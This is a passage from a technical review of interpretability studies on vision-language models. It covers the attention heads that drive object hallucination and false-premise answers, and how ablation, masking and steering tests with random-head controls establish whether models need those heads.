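The driving effects were on average 1.51 times as large in total as the resisting effects, but they were spread over more heads. The five strongest driving heads accounted for 14.0% of the driving effect, while the five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of the resisting effect. When Jiang and colleagues ablated the driving heads, the share of answers that followed the false premise fell in every model, from 69.0% to 42.9% in InternVL3-8B but only from 30.5% to 25.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Ablating the resisting heads raised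 that share.

Ablating random heads made little difference, but the random heads came from all layers, while the driving and resisting heads are mostly in the middle and deep ones. Random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control. The driving heads found with false objects also mattered for false attributes and relations, so they probably respond to premises in general.

This conflict differs from the one Lietzow and colleagues studied. There, a driving head could copy "dog" from the question, but "What color is the strawberry here?" doesn't mention red. The driving heads also may not be the ones that promote false objects in captions, where the prompt contains no false premise.

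### Following the color through the model

The four explanations predict that the strawberry's color disappears at different points. To find where, researchers could take a photograph of a blue strawberry that the model calls red and make four checks:

1. Train a small classifier to tell blue from red using only the strawberry's image tokens.
2. Move the strawberry to another part of the picture and see whether the attention follows it.
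3. Copy the output of the heads that attend to the strawberry into a run on the same photograph with a red strawberry, and see whether "blue" becomes more probable.
4. Compare the model's scores for "blue" and "red" after the middle layers, before the late ones have acted.

| Cause of the error | Color readable from image tokens | Attention follows the strawberry | Copied heads raise "blue" | "Blue" ahead after middle layers |
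|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry too small | no | yes | no | no |
| Attention on a sink | yes | no | no | no |
| Heads copy little about color | yes | yes | no | no |
| Late layers override the image | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each cause also suggests a different repair. If the strawberry is too small, adding an enlarged crop should change the answer to "blue", but adding the same crop blurred to the original level of detail should not. If late layers override the image, ablating the heads responsible should restore "blue", while ablating random heads from the same layers should not.

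These causes are not always easy to tell apart. A classifier may detect a trace of blue too faint for the model's own heads to use, so an error caused by the strawberry's small size could look like a copying problem. Two causes can also combine, for instance if a small strawberry gives a weak color signal and the model fills in the color from memory. In that case, either giving the model an enlarged crop or removing the late heads might be enough to change the answer to "blue".

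## Heads that raise the probability of false objects

When a model describes a photograph freely, the prompt does not mention the false object, so no head can copy it from the prompt. To find the heads that make such an object likely, Yang and colleagues removed components of LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time. They call a head a hallucination head if removing it lowers the probability of false objects more than that of true ones.

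### Removing one component at a time

Yang and colleagues had the model describe 1,500 images from COCO's training set and used the COCO labels to mark each object word as true or false. They then set the output of one component to zero, left the caption as it was, and recalculated the probability of each false object word at its place in the caption. The influence of a component $c$ is the average drop:

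$$I_c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[y_t\text{ is false}]\,\bigl[P_M(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})-P_{M\setminus c}(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})\bigr].$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, $y_t$ the word at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the caption before that step. $M$ is the intact model, $M\setminus c$ is the model without component $c$, and $m$ is the number of false object words. Because the preceding text stays fixed, the score measures how much the component supported a word the model actually wrote, not what the model would have written without it.

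Yang and colleagues first compared whole attention modules with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs). Removing an attention module had about 3.5 times as much influence on false objects as removing an MLP, although the MLPs have twice as many parameters. This is a reason to look at attention, but it is only weak evidence about hallucination in particular, because the comparison covers only false words. Removing an attention module might affect true words just as much.

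### Comparing false words with true ones

Some heads support nearly every word the model writes, so removing one of them lowers the probability of false objects along with everything else. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract a head's influence on true objects from its influence on false ones:

$$I_{h}^{\text{contrastive}}=I_{h}^{\text{false}}-I_{h}^{\text{true}}.$$

Suppose a caption of a street scene contains the false word "truck", to which the intact model gives a probability of 0.40, and the true word "bus", to which it gives 0.70. The table shows how removing each of three hypothetical heads would change these probabilities.

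| Head removed | "truck" (false) | "bus" (true) | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 |
| B | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.60 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.00 |
| C | 0.40 → 0.39 | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0.01 − 0.08 = −0.07 |

Heads A and B support "truck" equally, but only A counts as a hallucination head. Head C mainly supports the true word, and Yang and colleagues call such heads non-hallucination heads.

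Real scores are much smaller. The scale on the paper's map of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads ends at 0.01, so even a strong hallucination head typically changes the probability of false words by only about one percentage point more than it changes the probability of true words. Removing one head would therefore rarely change which word the model picks.

To test whether the subtraction matters, Yang and colleagues chose 20 heads by each score and cut off their attention to text whenever it was high. CHAIR_S fell from 51.8 to 41.8 with the heads chosen by their influence on false words alone, and to 29.6 with those chosen by the contrastive score. The ranking of the heads was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between rankings from 500 and 1,000 images.

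However, the subtraction does not remove the effect of position. Since false objects tend to come late, a head with more influence on late words, true or false, would get a positive score merely because late words are more often false. Comparing words at the same position, as Zohrabi and colleagues did for image attention, would address this problem. Some of the words counted as false probably name real objects that the COCO annotators missed.

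### What the top 20 heads have in common

Most of the 20 highest-scoring heads are in the middle and late layers of LLaVA-1.5, and so are most of the 20 lowest-scoring heads. A head's layer is therefore not enough to tell whether it raises or lowers the probability of false objects.

The hallucination and non-hallucination heads differ more in what they attend to. The hallucination heads put 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image, where text includes the user's instruction and the caption so far but not the system tokens. In the non-hallucination heads, the two amounts differed by a factor of only 1.35. In MiniGPT-4, the hallucination heads were in the second half of the network and also put much more attention on text than on the image.

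*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) adds a comparison with average heads. The preference for text was strongest in the 20 heads whose removal most reduced the probability of false words, weaker in average heads, and weakest in heads whose removal had little effect. The heads were selected only by their effect on false words, so the first group may include heads like B in the example.

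Attention to text is not enough to identify a hallucination head. Yang and colleagues found that head 4 in layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5 relies heavily on text but has no influence on hallucination. They suggest that such heads keep the language fluent, and they treat a preference for text as a symptom of hallucination heads rather than a criterion for identifying them. Wang and colleagues also caution against judging heads by their attention, because the layers where image attention best separated true from false objects varied between models.

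*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* nevertheless uses attention as a first filter. It shortlists heads whose attention to the image drops around false object words, then ablates them and measures the change in the log probability of those words, which leaves 32 heads. The filter reduces the number of ablations, but it may discard some of the heads that Yang and colleagues consider most important, because a head that always attends to text has little image attention to begin with.

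Larger models seem to have fewer hallucination heads. Yang and colleagues counted the heads whose score was more than a quarter of the highest score in the same model. They found 42 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 (4.1% of its heads), 37 in the 13-billion-parameter version (2.3%) and 10 in the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 (0.3%). These counts are hard to compare because one head with an unusually high score raises the cutoff for every other head in its model. The largest model also belongs to a later generation, with different training data and a different language model, so size may not explain the difference.

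### Patterns inherited from the language model

A head that attends mostly to text may have kept the behavior it had before the language model was trained on images. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave Vicuna-7B, the text model that LLaVA-1.5 is built on, the same question and caption as LLaVA-1.5, with a placeholder where the image would be. They compared how each head distributed its attention over the caption's words in the two models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional.

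The similarity was 0.84 for the top hallucination head and 0.63 for the top non-hallucination head. The gap was larger for MiniGPT-4 and its base model, Llama 2, where the similarities were 0.93 and 0.59, respectively.

Yang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning, the training on about 665,000 examples that teaches the model to answer questions about images. They saved attention maps throughout training and measured how much the maps differed from those at the start. The maps of the top three hallucination heads changed more slowly than those of the top three non-hallucination heads.

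These results suggest that some hallucination heads kept much of their behavior from the text model, but they don't show that this behavior causes false objects. A head that reads mainly text would probably change little when the model learns to use images, so its resemblance to Vicuna may be another consequence of its preference for text. A head that keeps the language fluent, such as head 4 in layer 31, could resemble its counterpart in Vicuna just as closely without promoting any false object. The comparison over the course of training also covers only six heads.

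### A score from a single run

Ablating heads one at a time is slow, because each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads needs its own run. Qian and colleagues proposed two scores, which they calculate for all heads in one run. One estimates how much a head raises the probability of a word, and the other measures how much the head attends to the image.

For the first, they take the vector $z$ that enters a layer at the current position and convert it directly into word probabilities, as if the remaining layers did not exist. They do the same after adding the output $H_h$ of one head, and compare the results:

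$$\Delta_h(r)=\log P(r\mid z+H_h)-\log P(r\mid z).$$

The head's score is its average $\Delta_h$ on true words minus its average on false words. For short answers, the score is calculated the same way, with the correct answer in place of the true words and the incorrect answers in place of the false words. A low score indicates that the head promotes hallucination, whereas for the contrastive influence score a high value does.

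Suppose that adding a head raises the probability of "bus" from 0.10 to 0.11 and that of "truck" from 0.02 to 0.03. The log probabilities increase by 0.095 and 0.405, so the score is −0.31. Both probabilities rise by one percentage point, but the score is negative because that is a larger proportional increase for "truck" (a half) than for "bus" (a tenth).

Qian and colleagues call this the text-to-text score because they expect the preceding text to strongly influence the output. However, the formula does not separate text from image, since $H_h$ contains everything the head copies, including what it reads from the image tokens.

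The shortcut also misses indirect effects. If an early head copies information that later heads turn into "truck", the word may not become more likely until many layers after that early head. Ablation captures this effect because the remaining layers still run. The score therefore works better for heads near the end of the network, where the vector is already close to its final form.

The second score, which Qian and colleagues call the image-to-text score, uses attention alone. It takes the first mention of each object, since the model can base later mentions on its own text. For objects that are present, it measures the head's attention to the image region that shows them. For absent objects, it measures attention to the whole image:

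$$S_h=\operatorname*{mean}_{r\text{ present}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{region}(r)}a_h(r\to i)\;-\;\operatorname*{mean}_{r\text{ absent}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}}a_h(r\to i).$$

Suppose an image contains a bus but no truck. If a head puts 0.20 of its attention on the bus at the word "bus" and 0.05 on the whole image at the word "truck", its score is 0.15. A head with a high score attends to an object that is in the image when the model names it, but puts little attention on the image when the model names an object that is absent.

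The second part of this formula assumes that a good head should attend less to the image when the object is absent, though a head might need to attend to the whole image to detect that absence. Qian and colleagues dropped this part for Qwen-VL-Chat, where most heads give noticeable attention to most patches, because subtracting that attention would have favored heads that don't attend to the image.

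Qian and colleagues calculated the image-to-text score separately for objects named in the prompt and objects named in the answer, and the two resulting rankings of heads were largely uncorrelated. The text-to-text rankings also depended on the question format.

In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a blender on a kitchen counter and added two bowls that were not there. When it wrote "bowls", the ten heads most prone to promoting hallucination attended strongly to the word "blender", while the ten best image heads did not attend to the relevant part of the picture. This fits the idea that the preceding text led the model to add the bowls, but the example shows only where the heads attended, not what caused the error.

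### Heads that repeat a false number

Sometimes the false information comes from the prompt. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, tested this by asking models to describe one to five more objects than a picture contained. For a picture of three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image." They used CountBench, a set of 491 images for testing how well models count, and kept only the images that a model counted correctly when asked directly.

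With two to four objects in the image, the three models usually gave the true number but repeated the false number in the prompt in about 20–40% of cases. With more than four objects, they repeated it in up to 80–90% of cases. Some described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models were also less confident of the correct number in larger groups, which may have made them easier to mislead.

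To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues replaced one head's output at every position with its average over all positions in the same input. This removes the head's information about any particular token, such as the "4", without setting its output to zero. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the prompt's number to the true one. Replacing the output of the top-ranked head did so in 49.0% of cases in LLaVA-OneVision, 38.9% in Qwen2-VL and 31.2% in Janus-Pro.

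They then removed the top heads all at once, ten each in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro and three in Qwen2-VL. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table gives the percentage of answers with each number when the prompt overstated the count.

| Model | Number in the answer | Intact | Random heads removed | Top heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
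| LLaVA-OneVision | prompt's | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | true | 45.7 | 48.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | prompt's | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | true | 37.7 | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro | prompt's | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 |
| Janus-Pro | true | 30.5 | 34.0 | 70.9 |

The effects are large, and the control is strict because the random heads come from the same layers. But removing the heads was more reliable at stopping the models from repeating the prompt than at making them count correctly. After the removal, 16% to 26% of the answers that contained a number were still wrong, and most of these gave a number other than the one in the prompt.

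The same heads also led the models to repeat false colors from the prompt, which makes the finding more convincing because Rudman and colleagues had not chosen the heads for that task. They asked the models to describe, for example, a purple banana when the banana in the picture was yellow. Removing the heads lowered the share of answers that gave the prompt's color from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. Part of this drop came from answers that named no color, which made up 10% to 16% of answers after the removal.

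LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share a language model, Qwen2, but have different image encoders. Their top two heads were the same, as were five of their top ten. Four of those five were in the first layer, which held seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten and five of Qwen2-VL's. That layer has 28 heads, so random choices of seven and five would share 1.25 on average. This overlap is stronger evidence of inheritance from Qwen2 than similar attention maps are, because these heads have a measured effect on the answer. But Rudman and colleagues did not run Qwen2 without images, so similar visual training could also have given these heads the same role in both models.

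The heads differed in what they attended to. The top head in LLaVA-OneVision attended mostly to nearby text, while the top head in Janus-Pro attended almost entirely to image tokens. A head that attends mostly to the image can therefore still help the model repeat a false number from the prompt.

Their location also differs from that of the heads found with captions. Rudman and colleagues found many of them in the first layers, while Yang and colleagues found the caption heads in the middle and late layers. The task could explain this, since early layers process a number that is already in the prompt, while a false object in a caption appears only as the model writes. When Liu and colleagues asked yes/no questions that named an absent object, they also found that components more active in wrong answers were concentrated in early layers. But Jiang and colleagues, whose questions also contained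 false premises, found the heads that drove wrong answers mostly in middle and deep layers. The models and the ways of measuring a head's effect differed between these studies, so the presence of false information in the prompt can't fully explain where the heads are.

### From a lower probability to a cause

Zero ablation could lower the probability of "truck" just because the later layers malfunction on an unfamiliar input. When Yang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average instead of zero, the new ranking of heads had a correlation of 0.96 with the original. When they measured the effect in log probabilities instead of probabilities, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.89.

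These checks make it unlikely that zeroing produced the overall ranking, but they cover all 1,024 heads. The top 20 are only 2% of them, so which heads make the top 20 could change noticeably without lowering the correlation much. Jiang and colleagues avoid artificial values by copying each head's output from a run with a neutral question, though this detects only effects that differ between the two questions.

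Removing only one head can also hide its influence, because a backup head can compensate. Restoring heads one at a time in a run without the information instead overstates their combined influence. If either of two heads is enough, each restores the full effect alone, so their separate effects add up to twice their joint effect.

Liu and colleagues found a similar overlap when they restored attention modules and MLPs in runs with a noisy image. On average, restoring a group together had 32% of the effect expected from adding up its members' individual effects, ignoring signs. They tested whole modules, so the figure does not apply directly to single heads.

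Tests on single heads also don't predict the effect of removing a group. Rudman and colleagues removed groups of different sizes and measured how often the model's answer changed from the number in the prompt to the correct one.

| Model | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 49.0% | 72.4% | 73.7% | 83.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 31.2% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 38.9% | 67.1% | 66.9% | 3.4% |

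In LLaVA-OneVision, the separate success rates of the top three heads add up to 117%, so the heads must correct many of the same answers. In Qwen2-VL, removing any one of the top ten heads corrected some answers, but removing all ten together corrected almost none. Rudman and colleagues think that removing all ten damaged the model's ability to write an answer, so they settled on three heads for this model.

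Removing heads can also affect a model's answers by changing what the remaining heads do. After Rudman and colleagues removed the top heads, attention to the image rose in all three models, by as much as 12 percentage points in one layer of LLaVA-OneVision. This shift may partly explain the better answers. They acknowledge that they did not trace such secondary changes, so their results show that removing the heads changes the answer, but not that these heads carry the number themselves.

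Finally, a head may support true and false objects equally and still get a high contrastive score. For example, a head might support any object likely to appear in a street, so that removing it lowers the log-odds of each such word, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 0.5. If "truck" has a probability of 0.40 but no truck is in the image, its probability falls to 0.29. If there is a bus in the image, and other heads that read the image have already raised "bus" to 0.95, its probability falls only to 0.92. The head's score is 0.11 − 0.03 = 0.08, although removing it lowers the log-odds of both words by the same amount.

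Such a head does help cause the false object, but it isn't specialized in false objects. Using log probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In this example it widens the gap, with a drop of 0.33 for "truck" and 0.03 for "bus". If false objects tend to have lower probabilities than true ones, many heads that only follow the context would look like hallucination heads. This effect cannot explain the heads with clearly negative scores, which support true objects more than false ones.

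Jiang and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing the false and the true answer at the same position. If a head raises the scores of both answers equally, the difference between their log probabilities stays the same. They use "driving head" to describe only a head's effect and make no claim about what information it carries. Captions are harder to test this way because no single true word belongs in place of a false object.

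Rudman and colleagues tested more directly whether the heads they identified also support legitimate copying. They asked the models to repeat a sentence about an object if the image contained it. With the heads removed, LLaVA-OneVision still succeeded in 100% of cases, Janus-Pro in 99% and Qwen2-VL in 96%. Removing the heads therefore did not disable copying in general, although a short sentence that agrees with the image may be easy enough for other heads to copy.

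## Whether the model needs the heads that have been found

Attention scores can identify heads that attend to the right part of an image, but only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on them. Some researchers test whether the heads are necessary by hiding the image from them and measuring how much performance falls. Others test whether the heads can be steered by forcing them to attend to a chosen region and measuring how far the answer changes to match it. Park and colleagues only masked their visual retrieval heads, and Gandikota and Bau only steered their gaze heads, so these studies don't show whether the retrieval heads can be steered or whether the gaze heads are necessary.

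A set of heads can have either property without the other. For example, a model might be shown a photograph with a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and asked "Which animal is on the left?" The table gives the probability of "cat" after interventions on two invented sets of heads.

| Intervention | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| image hidden from the heads | 0.95 | 0.50 |
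| heads forced onto the cat | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| heads forced onto the dog | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The heads in Set A normally attend to the question and take almost no information from the image. The model doesn't need them, since hiding the image from them doesn't change the answer. Other heads supply the information about the cat. But forcing Set A's attention onto the dog can still steer the model, because these heads then copy so much information about the dog that the later layers use it.

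The heads in set B compare the positions of the two animals. Without them, the model still recognizes a cat and a dog, but its answer about which is on the left is no better than chance. Forcing these heads to attend to either animal alone prevents the comparison just as hiding the image does, so it can't be used to steer the answer.

### Twelve sets of heads and their controls

Kadir and Sonntag ran both tests on the same heads of Qwen3-VL-8B. They built twelve sets, each with the 100 top-scoring heads out of 1,152, by varying the images, the question, and where they measured attention from. The images were strips of six comic panels or six COCO photographs. The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the generated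 answer. Gaze heads are those selected using the position question and the last token.

For each set they drew layer-matched random heads, excluding the set's own members. They used 20 random sets as controls for most of the twelve and 250 for the two that name an object and read attention from the question's words. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the discovered one, its p-value is

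$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With 20 random sets, $p$ can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. That is too high when testing twelve sets, because the standard correction multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve. With 250 random sets, the minimum is 1/251, or 0.048 after the correction. The other ten sets were compared with only 20 random sets each, so they could not have passed, whatever they scored.

### Hiding the image

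The necessity test uses photographs from ImageNet, a labeled collection that played no part in choosing the heads. The model sees one photograph and four options, and has to answer which of them the photograph shows. Kadir and Sonntag compare a matched photograph, which shows the correct option $c$, with a mismatched one, which shows none of the four:

$$\text{NCS}(S)=\bigl[P(c)-P(c\mid S\text{ masked})\bigr]_{\text{matched}}-\bigl[P(c)-P(c\mid S\text{ masked})\bigr]_{\text{mismatched}}.$$

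NCS stands for Necessity Contrast Score, and $P(c)$ is the probability of the correct letter among the four. Masking stops the heads in $S$ from attending to any image token.

| Question | Attention source | Score, comics | Score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | last prompt token | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| position | question's words | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| position | generated answer | 0.017 | 0.038 |
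| object | last prompt token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
| object | question's words | 0.116 | 0.126 |
| object | generated answer | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The random control sets averaged within 0.004 of zero in every row. All four sets of heads found from the question's words beat all their controls, but none of the four sets found from the last token did so. The two highest-scoring sets also beat all 250 of their controls, by 17 to 19 standard deviations.

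The model needs these heads only to a degree. In a repeat of the experiment, masking the strongest set of 100 heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.995 to 0.883, so the model still answered most questions correctly. Masking fewer heads had a much smaller effect. The scores for comics and COCO were 0.036 and 0.015 with the top 20 heads masked, 0.041 and 0.029 with 60, and 0.116 and 0.126 with 100. One possible reason for the jump between 60 and 100 is that the remaining heads can make up for the loss of 60 but not of 100.

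The mismatched photograph controls poorly for general damage to the model. The model is already guessing on those questions, with a probability of 0.217 for the correct letter, so damage can't lower that probability much further. Kadir and Sonntag therefore masked other large groups of heads: those that attend most to text, those that attend most to the first prompt token (a common attention sink), three whole layers, and random groups of 200 and 400. None scored above 0.025. Hiding the image from 400 random heads, a third of the model's heads, lowered performance on the matched photographs by one percentage point, while hiding it from the 100 discovered heads lowered it by eleven.

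High image attention doesn't explain the result either. The 100 heads that attend most to the image scored −0.002, although 38 to 48 of them also appear in each of the four sets found from the question's words. This agrees with Kim and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between a head's image attention and its contribution to the answer.

A stricter version of the test uses four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Only one of them shows the correct option, and the heads lose sight of one photograph at a time:

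$$\text{NCS}_{\text{grid}}(S)=P(c\mid\text{another photograph hidden})-P(c\mid\text{correct photograph hidden}).$$

Both terms involve the same heads and the same amount of the image, so general damage cancels out within each question. Graying out the correct photograph for the whole model gave a score of 0.716, the highest that masking could achieve. The COCO set for named objects and question words scored 0.333, almost half that. All eight sets found from the question's words or the answer scored at least 0.18, while the four found from the last token scored at most 0.007.

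Two of those four still beat all 100 of their random controls, one with a score of 0.001, because the random scores hardly varied. A low p-value therefore doesn't by itself show that the model depends much on a set of heads.

The sets also ranked differently on the grid. The COCO set for named objects and generated answers scored only 0.010 on single photographs but 0.181 on the grid. Park and colleagues had found that the output was the better attention source for writing box coordinates. The attention source that finds the most necessary heads seems to depend on the task.

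### Where in the prompt the heads read the image

A head computes its attention separately at every position, so researchers can hide the image from it at only some positions. Kadir and Sonntag did this with the COCO set that scored 0.126.

| Positions at which the heads cannot see the image | Necessity score |
|---|---|
| all | 0.126 |
| text after the image, except the last token | 0.140 |
| image tokens | −0.001 |
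| last prompt token | 0.000 |

The text after the image is mainly the question and its options, and masking there produces the whole effect. Masking at the last token has no effect, although the model predicts its answer letter from that position. These heads probably copy image information to the earlier text, such as the word "truck" in one of the options, and other heads then carry the result to the end of the prompt. A head that attends to the right object from the last token may be reading information the model has already collected elsewhere.

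Kim and colleagues asked a question that listed no answer options, and found instead that image information went directly to the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. The two results may not conflict, because the text that Kadir and Sonntag masked includes all but the last of those tokens. Masking the options and these tokens separately would show which matter.

### Forcing the heads to attend elsewhere

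The steering test again uses a grid of four photographs, with one answer option for each. Kadir and Sonntag add a constant $\beta$ to the attention scores of the chosen photograph's tokens, before the softmax, and subtract it from those of the other three. They steer the heads first to the correct photograph and then to a wrong one:

$$\text{CERS}(S)=P(c\mid S\to\text{correct photograph})-P(c\mid S\to\text{wrong photograph}).$$

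The name stands for Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering. If the probability of the correct letter is 0.60 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, the score is 0.15. Side effects cancel out if they don't depend on the direction of steering. The table compares each discovered set with the average of 20 layer-matched random sets.

| Question | Attention source | Comics, discovered | Comics, random | COCO, discovered | COCO, random |
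|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | last prompt token | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| position | question's words | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| position | generated answer | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| object | last prompt token | −0.303 | 0.303 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| object | question's words | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| object | generated answer | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

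The set with the highest necessity score steered the answer about as well as its random controls, at 0.148 against 0.147. The discovered set did not beat all 20 random sets in any row. The comics set for named objects and question words came closest, with two random sets matching or beating it. No discovered set stood out on a second grid either, which used 100 random sets for each comparison.

Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, and even sets with heads in exactly the same layers differed by up to 1.1. Because the controls vary this much, the test could easily miss a moderate advantage of the discovered heads. The steering result is therefore weaker evidence than the necessity result, where the random scores had a standard deviation of only 0.007.

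The strength of the steering probably explains much of the spread. Kadir and Sonntag set $\beta$ to 10,000, the default in Gandikota and Bau's code. Raising the scores of one photograph's tokens by that much leaves every other token, including the text, with a weight of practically zero. The random heads put only about 5% of their attention on the image before the intervention. Afterward they put all of it on one photograph and lose whatever they normally read from the text. The test is therefore more a measure of what happens when any 100 heads are forced to attend to an image than of what the discovered heads normally do.

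A small pilot with weaker steering supports this explanation. At $\beta=3$, the two sets for named objects and question words scored 0.869 (comics) and 0.789 (COCO), while the best of five random sets scored 0.029 and 0.347. The comics version of the gaze-head set also beat its five controls, but the COCO version didn't. With five random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, so the pilot is only suggestive.

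Weak steering could preserve the difference between heads. Suppose one head puts 16.5% of its attention on the image and another puts 5.6%, the averages for the COCO set and its random controls, and each spreads that attention evenly over the four photographs. With $\beta=3$, the steered photograph gets about half of the first head's attention and a quarter of the second's. With $\beta=10{,}000$, it gets all the attention of both heads.

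### Studies with a single random set

Random sets vary widely in score, which is a serious problem for steering studies that use only one random set as a control. A discovered set scoring 0.15 would seem much better than random next to a control at −0.34, and much worse next to one at 0.84. Neither comparison would show where the discovered set ranks among random sets.

In Gandikota and Bau's experiment, the 14.6% for random heads came from one set in layers 20 to 35. When they drew the heads from the lower half of the gaze ranking instead, the figure rose to 38.6%, still far below the 83.1% for gaze heads. In a separate test of five steering strengths, random heads never exceeded 15.2%, and gaze heads did best at the strongest setting. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Kadir and Sonntag, whose version of the gaze-head set, found with comics, scored −0.003.

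Gandikota and Bau had a language model judge written answers, while Kadir and Sonntag measured the probability of a letter. Kadir and Sonntag point out that the judge in the released code must always pick a panel, but this would push the score for meaningless answers toward one in six, far below 83%. So gaze heads may well steer descriptions of comic strips better than other heads do. Because the experiment had only one control, it is worth repeating with more random sets of heads.

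Studies that mask heads are less vulnerable to this problem. Nearly every random set in the necessity tests scored close to zero, so a single set would usually have been representative. Park and colleagues used only one random set and did not match it by layer, but the gap they found is so large that a different set is unlikely to close it.

In some of their experiments, Kadir and Sonntag compare the gaze heads with only one random set of heads. On eleven pointing tasks, the top 20 gaze heads had a steering score of 0.139 and the random set scored 0.102, 73% as much. By their own argument, another random set could have given a very different percentage. They repeated the experiment on eight other models, with all fourteen of their tasks. The single random set scored below zero or barely above it on every model, while the gaze heads scored above zero on seven.

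### How far the necessity result extends

The full comparison of twelve sets covers only Qwen3-VL-8B. The heads found by combining named objects and question words were also necessary in Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, with 20 random sets as controls, but the scores were lower, at 0.054 and 0.029. All 25 sets found from the question's words or the answer in five other models beat their control, which was a single random set per comparison.

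The result for the last token is less general. In Qwen3.5-9B, the gaze-head set had a necessity score of 0.223, about the same as the other sets. LLaVA-1.5 was not tested.

All of these tests also have the model choose a letter, whereas most work on hallucinated objects concerns captions. The difference could matter a great deal for the masking result, since Qian and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 needs direct access to the image much more for captions than for yes/no answers. In a caption, each new word is briefly the last token, and there are no answer options whose tokens already hold the relevant evidence. Heads that the model can do without at the last token of a multiple-choice question may be necessary when it writes a caption.

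### Where to look and where to intervene

Heads that a model needs for a task are not always the best ones to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the parts a model needs are the best ones to edit. They used GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

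To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of the university so that the model no longer answered "Spain". They then restored the multi-layer perceptron outputs of a few neighboring layers from the normal run and measured how much of the probability of "Spain" this recovered. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer to make the model answer "Sweden". If the location of a fact were a good guide to editing, the edit would work best in the layers where restoring the outputs had the largest effect.

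Edits did not work better in the layers where a fact was located. In layer 6, where this editing method is normally applied, the correlation between location and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the fact's location raised this to 94.8%. Location was hardly more useful for predicting how well a fact could be erased or strengthened.

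Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, since every layer adds to the same vector. Their experiments concern short factual sentences and whole layers, so they don't show whether the same is true of attention heads.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with heads. In Alpaca-7B, another text model, they selected the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to those outputs made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than the same method on 16 random sets of heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five was good at separating true answers from false ones.

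Many random controls are therefore not enough if the edit happens to suit the selected heads. Likewise, the results of the pilot with weaker steering suggest that some discovered heads respond better to that intervention, but other heads might control the answer equally well with a different one.

A method can reduce hallucinated objects by changing heads that don't normally cause them. Heads that do cause them may be a poor place to intervene, for example because the model also needs those heads to name objects that are in the image. Someone who only wants better captions can choose heads by how changing them affects the captions. A claim about what causes the hallucinations needs separate evidence from the unmodified model, such as how ablating the heads affects the words it originally wrote.

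In vision-language models, the choice of heads seems to matter for some edits. For example, *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compares heads located for matching two images with random heads from the same layers and with heads matched for attention. In one of four comparisons, the attention-matched heads closed about 40% of the gap between the random and located heads. In the other three, they did about as well as the random heads.

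*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* reports a larger difference for captions. After training restricted to 32 selected heads, CHAIR_S on 200 images was 10.0%, compared with 40.0% after identical training of layer-matched random heads. Chance variation between images is far too small to explain the 30-point gap. But the comparison used only one random set, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with other heads or another training run.

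## Whether the same heads are found across prompts, tasks and models

A model may not have one fixed list of localization heads or hallucination heads, although researchers often write as if it did. Repeating the same search might return different heads, the heads might lose their role when the prompt or task changes, and another model might have no counterparts to them. Each possibility needs its own test, because a search can return the same heads every time for one kind of question and mostly different ones for another.

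### Repeating the search

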